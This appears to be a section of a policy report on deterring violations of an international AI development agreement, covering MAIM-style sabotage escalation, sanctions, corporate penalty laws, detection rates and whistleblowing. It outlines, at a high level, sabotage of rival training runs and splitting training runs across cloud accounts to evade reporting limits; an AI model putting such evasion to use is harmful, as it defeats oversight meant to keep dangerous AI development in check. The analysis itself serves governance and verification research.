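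The credibility of a strike also depends on how sure the attacker is that the project exists and that bombing would end it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that leaders see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if a rival's project continues and a 5 percent chance of an equally bad nuclear war if they bomb it. If they are certain on both points, attacking is the smaller risk. If they are only 40 percent sure the project exists, leaving it alone carries a 4 percent risk, and attacking becomes the larger one. They would also need to know where the cluster was. Scher and colleagues defend pre-emptive strikes as self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to self-defense after an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how much earlier a state may act.

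Another gap in the draft is that a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, including any member under suspicion. While the council had only the United States and China as members, either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The other could then choose only between mild steps and an attack based on whatever evidence it already had.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

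Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, would not need a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, modeled the idea on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that made a bid for dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. The steps, in order of severity, are:

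1. **Espionage** against developers' staff, devices and buildings.
2. **Covert sabotage**, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. **Open cyberattacks** on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. **Physical attacks** on the same targets.
5. **Wider hostilities**, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI superpowers already deter one another with the threat of sabotage, because sabotage is fairly easy and protection is very expensive. Building a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and still leave it exposed to hackers and insiders. They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, but they doubt that a treaty would last without the threat of force.

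MAIM has advantages as a response to a violation. One state can carry out covert sabotage without convincing others that a violation occurred or revealing its evidence. Because training runs are unpredictable, the victim may not realize it was sabotaged, which lowers the risk of retaliation.

Yet this secrecy weakens deterrence. A violator that blames a software fault will fix it and try again. Covert sabotage can still delay the project, but it won't deter a violator that doesn't notice it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that each side's readiness to disable the other's projects must be common knowledge. Their claim that MAIM already operates is hard to test, because successful sabotage would look like a technical failure and successful deterrence like caution. A government could also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack and strike back.

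The theory also fits large, visible data centers better than hidden ones. If spies haven't found a data center, no one can sabotage it. Rivals could still threaten other assets, but a leader might not yield. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials who fear losing an AI race may accept a double-digit risk of losing control of their own AI. Such officials might accept a similar risk of sabotage or war.

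Plan A's threat to destroy data centers works in a similar way. Its designers call it mutually assured compute destruction, because a side that carried it out would lose its own data centers too. A critic of the AI Futures Project objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. Radar gives clear warning of nuclear missiles, the critic argues, but the only sign of a dangerous AI project might be a disagreement among experts. A government might also carry out the threat for unrelated reasons, for instance because its economy depended less on AI than its rival's. One of the scenario's authors replied that transparency and this threat would significantly improve on the current situation, even without formal procedures.

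Friedman doubts that deliberately making data centers vulnerable would produce stability. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive a first strike, but exposed data centers would tempt each side to use or destroy them before the other did. A false alarm could then start the exchange that the threat was meant to prevent.

### Resuming development

The injured state could also leave the agreement and restart its own AI projects. This threat is credible because the state can carry it out without getting anyone else's consent, publishing its evidence or attacking anybody. The United States did much the same when it withdrew from the INF Treaty.

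How much this hurts the violator depends on its rival's resources and on timing. A state with large declared sites would restart with many times the computing power of the hidden cluster. If it found the cluster early, the violator would probably lose the resulting race. If it found the cluster only when the violator was close to a decisive result, restarting might come too late. A state with few chips could hardly make the threat.

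Resuming AI development would also defeat the purpose of the agreement, because governments that signed out of fear of superintelligence would be answering one dangerous project with several. A violator might bet that these governments would rather tolerate a small hidden cluster than start a race they believed could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues write that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of giving up the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Resuming is easier to justify if the injured state does only limited work and stops when the violator opens its site.

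Exclusion from the chip trade is a milder penalty. Under the MIRI draft, parties could sell AI chips to one another but would normally refuse sales to states outside the agreement. A violator that had to leave the agreement would lose its foreign supply. This would be serious for a state that imports all its chips, less serious for China, and least serious for the United States and its closest suppliers.

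### Several responses at once

The most severe responses are probably the least likely, but a cheater has to consider all of them together. Suppose the other parties might respond in three ways after someone detects the hidden cluster, with chances and losses invented for the example.

| Response | Chance after detection | Loss to the violator | Expected loss, with 59% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
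| Resuming development | 80% | Equal to the gain | 47% of the gain |
| Sanctions | 60% | Half the gain | 18% |
| Destroying the cluster | 20% | The gain itself, plus twice as much again | 35% |
| All three | | | 100% |

No single response would deter the state, but the expected losses from all of them together almost exactly offset what it hoped to gain. A slightly larger penalty or a slightly higher chance of detection would therefore be enough to deter it. The expected losses add up even if the responses tend to happen together, provided that each does as much damage as it would alone.

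The parties could make the milder responses more likely by agreeing in advance on the consequences of a given finding. A government that imposed sanctions would then be applying a rule rather than starting a dispute. The rule should take effect only after an investigation, since most alarms would be false.

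## How deterring companies differs from deterring states

Companies own most of the chips that an agreement would limit, so governments would have to deter private developers as well as one another. Cheating stops being worthwhile for either a company or a state once the chance of punishment exceeds the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, but what counts as a gain or a loss differs greatly between the two.

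| | A state | A company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | A military or economic lead, perhaps a lasting one | Revenue and market share, which its government could later take away |
| Possible loss | Sanctions, sabotage, attack, a renewed race | Fines, lost licences, no more chips, prison for its managers |
| Who decides | A few leaders, usually beyond the reach of any court | Executives who may gain little personally and can go to prison |
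| Who can inspect | Foreign inspectors, where the state admits them | Its own government, with search warrants |
| Insiders' freedom to speak | The state controls the police and may call a report treason | The law can protect employees who report to their government |
| Who punishes | Other states, if they agree and accept the cost | A regulator or prosecutor, backed by courts |

If its government wants the agreement to work, a company is easier to deter than a state in almost every respect. However, a company can only lose what it owns, so a $100 million fine would do little to deter a firm with hardly any assets. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes a case in which a Florida real estate firm allegedly served as a front for sending Nvidia chips to China.

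### What existing fines could deter

No law punishes a company for breaking an international limit on AI training, because no such limit exists. The closest laws either require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, or restrict chip exports. Their penalties are a rough guide to how large a penalty legislators have been willing to set.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that conceals a serious incident or breaks its own safety plan. At the price Scher and colleagues give, $1 million would buy about 32 H100s. If a company stood to gain $100 million from a violation, a $1 million fine would deter it only if the chance of punishment were above 100/101, or about 99 percent.

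Even this overstates the deterrent, because the formula assumes that a company that gets caught also loses the $100 million. SB 53 does not provide for taking the gain back, so a company that pays $1 million and keeps $100 million comes out ahead even if punishment is certain. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and he or she might argue that one course of conduct involved many violations. A hundred violations would bring the fine to $100 million, but the Act does not specify how to count them.

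The table uses the same gain of $100 million with other penalties. The assumptions are a company with a yearly turnover of $20 billion, a training run that cost $1 billion, an illegal chip sale worth $500 million, and an exchange rate of one euro to one dollar.

| Law | Largest penalty in this example | Chance of punishment needed if the gain is lost | If the gain is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | 99% | Cannot deter |
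| New York, RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 97% | Cannot deter |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed), first violation | $100 million | 50% | 100% |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed), later violations | $300 million | 25% | 33% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 14% | 17% |
| US export controls, civil penalty | $1 billion | 9% | 10% |

The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026). An amendment cut these caps from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California made a similar cut, from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53. The original $10 million maximum would not have helped much, since a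 fine of that size still requires a 91 percent chance of punishment to deter a company. SB 1047, the earlier Californian bill, capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). The Commission can impose these fines for withholding documents or refusing access to a model, as well as for breaking the rules (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). An AI agreement would need similar penalties for refusing access, because a company with a hidden project would probably rather refuse an inspection than undergo one.

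A fine based on turnover grows with the company, but the gain from a violation may grow too. If a violation is worth 1 percent of yearly turnover, a 3 percent fine deters it if the chance of punishment is 25 percent. If the violation is worth 10 percent, the chance has to be 77 percent. These fines are also maximums, and a regulator may impose much less.

American export law looks severe by comparison. The US Code, as published by GovInfo, sets a civil fine of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violations carry a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

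The House committee nevertheless argues that exporters neglect their checks because the cap on civil penalties is too low. The committee is a political body campaigning for higher penalties, and the arithmetic only partly supports its argument. The cap is low compared with what a large cluster might be worth to its final user, but not compared with a dealer's profit. A 9 percent chance of the maximum fine should deter a dealer who earns 20 percent on each sale. Suppose a quarter of smuggling schemes become public, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, and a third of those end in the maximum fine. The chance of punishment is then about 8 percent, slightly too low to deter that dealer. In that case, punishing more of the known cases would help as much as raising the cap. The committee says that enforcement is short of resources and that criminal violations are extremely hard to prove.

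### Licences, prison and reputation

Fines as low as California's can't deter a company with much to gain, so deterrence would have to come from other losses. US export law already allows the government to revoke a company's licence and ban it from exporting (Justia, *2019 US Code*, 2019). For an AI developer, the equivalent would be losing the right to train models or buy chips. If that right were worth $5 billion to the company, a 2 percent chance of losing it would offset a gain of $100 million.

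However, a government might hesitate to ruin one of its leading companies. If the chance of detection is 28 percent but the government would withdraw the licence in only one detected case in ten, the chance of punishment is 2.8 percent, barely above the threshold. A shorter suspension would be less damaging and more believable.

Personal liability works differently because it affects the people who make the decision. An executive who owns 1 percent of the company gains only about $1 million from a $100 million violation. If going to prison would be as bad for him as losing $20 million, a 5 percent chance of it is enough to deter him. In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the company and two associates in March 2026. The House committee wants chief executives to certify high-risk export applications personally, with criminal liability for knowing or reckless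 falsehoods. This would make it harder for them to say they didn't know about a violation, but it could also encourage them to avoid finding out.

The best evidence on reputation comes from accounting fraud. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 companies against which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took action between 1978 and 2002. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the fraud was exposed and about $3.08 more. Legal penalties accounted for 36 cents of the additional loss and lost reputation for $2.71. If we treat the inflated dollar as the company's gain, the detection probability needed for deterrence is 25 percent with the reputational loss and 74 percent without it.

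Investors and customers may not punish an AI developer for violating an agreement as they would for fraud. They avoid a company that has cheated them, but they may not mind if it has endangered strangers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* that polluters' losses in market value were about the size of their legal penalties, leaving little sign of a reputational loss. A secret training run that produced a better product is closer to pollution than to accounting fraud, since customers might even be pleased with the result.

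### How often companies get caught

Nobody knows how many secret cartels exist, so economists infer the chance of catching one from those that were discovered. *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) examines 184 price-fixing conspiracies that American authorities prosecuted between 1961 and 1988. It uses a model in which cartels begin and end at random, and estimates the chance of being caught from how long the known ones lasted. In such a model, a 15 percent chance of being caught each year corresponds to an average life of six to seven years.

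The estimated chance of catching a cartel was at most 13 to 17 percent a year, an upper limit because the sample contains no cartel that escaped altogether. If the rate stayed constant, authorities would catch 24 to 31 percent of conspiracies within two years and 75 to 84 percent within ten.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much corporate fraud goes undetected, using the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and investors and journalists examined them unusually closely. If this scrutiny exposed every fraud among them, dividing the exposure rate at other companies by the rate at former Andersen clients gives the share of frauds normally detected, which was about a third. The true share is probably lower, because some of the former clients' frauds must have stayed hidden. The method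 also assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies.

The one-third figure for fraud is the share of frauds that ever come to light, while the 15 percent figure for cartels is a yearly detection rate, so the two can't be compared directly. At 15 percent a year, it would take about two and a half years to catch a third of cartels.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 percent of them, the media and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent and the SEC only 7 percent. An AI inspectorate that relied only on its own staff might likewise miss most violations that other people could have reported.

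### Leniency and rewards

Since 1993, the US Justice Department has promised immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses before an investigation begins. Each member then has to worry that another will confess first. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) counted the cartels that the department exposed in each half-year from 1985 to 2005. Discoveries rose just after the change and later fell below their old level. Miller reads this as a sign that detection improved and that fewer new cartels then formed. The later fall could also mean that the surviving cartels had got better at hiding, but that would not explain the initial rise.

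A covert AI project usually has one owner, so it lacks the rival partners that make leniency effective. Its suppliers could fill that role. A chip dealer, a cloud provider and a building contractor might each know enough to expose the project, and immunity for the first to report would give each of them a reason to report before the others.

Rewards have a similar effect on employees. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent elsewhere. The gap is large, but the comparison is not an experiment, and health care differs from other industries in other ways. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported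 being fired, quitting under pressure or being given different duties as a result of speaking up.

The SEC's whistleblower program paid out $600 million in rewards in 2023, according to Baker and colleagues. Rewards are capped at 30 percent of the penalties, so the tips must have contributed to at least $2 billion in penalties. A similar program would be weak under SB 53, because 30 percent of the largest fine is $300,000, probably less than many AI researchers earn in a year. A fixed reward would avoid this problem.

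SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't reward them. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act, and if the employee sues, the developer needs strong evidence that it acted for other reasons. The Act defines a covered employee as someone whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees keep their rights under an older California law. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments removed contractors from the definition, who might include the people building a data center.

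The new protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. An employee who told an international inspectorate about a hidden cluster would not be covered, so the parties to an agreement would have to add the inspectorate to the list.

### Whether these rates apply to AI developers

The cartel and fraud figures come from a country with independent courts, search warrants and a free press, so at best they indicate how likely a company is to be caught hiding a project from a government that wants to find it. If a company ran the hidden cluster in the invented case, the cartel rate would imply a 24 to 31 percent chance of detection over two years, compared with 83 percent from the five illustrative channels.

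The probability of detection could be higher for AI violations than for cartels. Customers of a cartel may never realize they are overpaying, whereas a large cluster leaves physical and financial traces. Only a few companies can afford one, so inspectors could watch each of them closely. A limit on training at declared sites could also come with technical monitoring that has no equivalent in cartel enforcement.

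Frauds and cartels often run for years, while a training run takes months. If the chance of detection is 15 percent a year, a run of 100 days has only a 4 percent chance of being detected. Fraud also harms investors, some of whom make money by exposing it, but few outsiders would profit from exposing an unlawful training run.

The chance of catching a company may depend heavily on how many insiders know about the violation. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited in papers on several AI models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out builders and suppliers. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a violation independently has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is then 5 percent with 50 insiders, 25 percent with 287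 and 71 percent with 1,254. Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of people needed by automating engineering. They also suggest that developers could be required to train automated engineers to report violations. A developer that wanted to cheat would then need someone to remove that behavior, and that person could report the violation.

### When a company deceives its own government

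A company without its own cluster would have to rent one, and it could split a large training run among several cloud accounts to keep each part below the reporting limit. Seferis and Fist compare this to splitting bank deposits to avoid the rules against money laundering. They think cloud providers could probably detect it. Providers already record how much computation each customer uses, and a central body could add up related jobs across accounts and companies.

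Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers could host such a run, that these providers know who their customers are, and that they would share records across borders. Their argument has not been tested on real cloud records. They say the method would fail if developers found a way to train the parts almost independently of one another. The experiments they cite that came closest to this used models far smaller than the leading ones.

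The aim is to slow the cheater down, since preventing all evasion is considered infeasible. Success would mean that a run that normally takes about 100 days took three years or more. At the 15 percent annual detection rate for cartels, the chance of catching the run would rise from 4 percent over 100 days to 39 percent over three years, and by then other developers would have moved ahead.

The weakest assumption may be that identity checks work. According to the House committee, the chipmaker TSMC made nearly three million components for the Chinese design firm Sophgo, which diverted them to Huawei, a company under American export restrictions. TSMC has since faced a possible $1 billion penalty. If a manufacturer with so much at stake could be wrong about who its customer was, a cloud provider could too.

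A state caught with a hidden cluster can blame a rogue company, and other states may struggle to tell whether that is true. Like the excuse of a malfunction, this claim makes punishment less likely. The other parties could accept it only if the state opened the site, surrendered the chips and prosecuted the managers. An honest government would lose little by doing this, but one that had ordered the project would have to end it and punish people for following its orders.

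### When a state protects its company

A government that wants the project to succeed can remove nearly every deterrent the table lists for companies. It can decline to prosecute, reimburse the company for a foreign fine and keep inspectors out. American officials who check how chipmaking tools are used in China already face some limits on access. The committee quotes a letter from House members saying that these officials need permission from the Chinese authorities, which can take weeks or months, and that security personnel escort them.

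Democracies can also shield companies. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. These are ordinary limits on what a US state can regulate, but they mean the law might do little to expose a covert federal project run through a private developer.

The remaining penalties are those that other countries can impose: cutting off the company's chips, seizing its assets abroad and arresting its executives when they travel. A company that sells worldwide has more to lose from these penalties than a state laboratory with no foreign customers, so a government planning to cheat might prefer to use the laboratory.

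Whistleblowers have the most to lose when state and company work together, because nobody at home will protect them. Baker and colleagues propose holding the compulsory meetings described earlier in a building that the verifier controls, because ordinary secure communication is not designed for people under video surveillance. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody would stand out by staying to talk. The verifier could ask employees to check the declarations about their own work, since someone who knows of no violation may still notice a wrong figure.

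Visits for everyone would be impractical at companies such as TSMC, which has about 100,000 employees, so the verifier would have to choose who goes. A state might send the wrong people, but any of them could reveal the deception. Baker and colleagues also propose asylum for those who report, and limits on what employees may disclose so that the visits can't be used to steal trade secrets. They are unsure whether any of this would work against a major effort to keep a project small and its staff loyal.

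### When a company operates abroad

A data center can be in one country, belong to a company from a second and serve a customer from a third. The House committee cites reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was using about 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a cloud company. American export controls did not prohibit this at the time. Under an agreement, Malaysia would have to declare the chips, while China would be better placed to know what ByteDance did with them.

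The operator's home government may have more influence than the host government. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of the investment. Chinese companies operated 8 percent, with 5 percent of the investment. International law recognizes a state's claim to regulate its own nationals abroad, so the US government could require the American operators to keep records, check their customers or cut off a customer.

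These figures are rough because data collection ended in 2024, investment is only a proxy for computing power, and public sources probably understate Chinese projects. The operator is also unidentified for 36 percent of the investment. Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim does not guarantee control, since the host government may claim authority over the same building.

Two governments with authority over the same company can deter it better than one. If each has an independent 30 percent chance of catching and punishing a violation, the company faces a 51 percent chance that at least one will. If each assumes that the other is watching and halves its effort, cutting its own chance to 15 percent, the combined chance falls to about 28 percent, slightly less than that of a single government at full effort. An agreement would therefore need to name the government responsible for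 each site and still let the other investigate.
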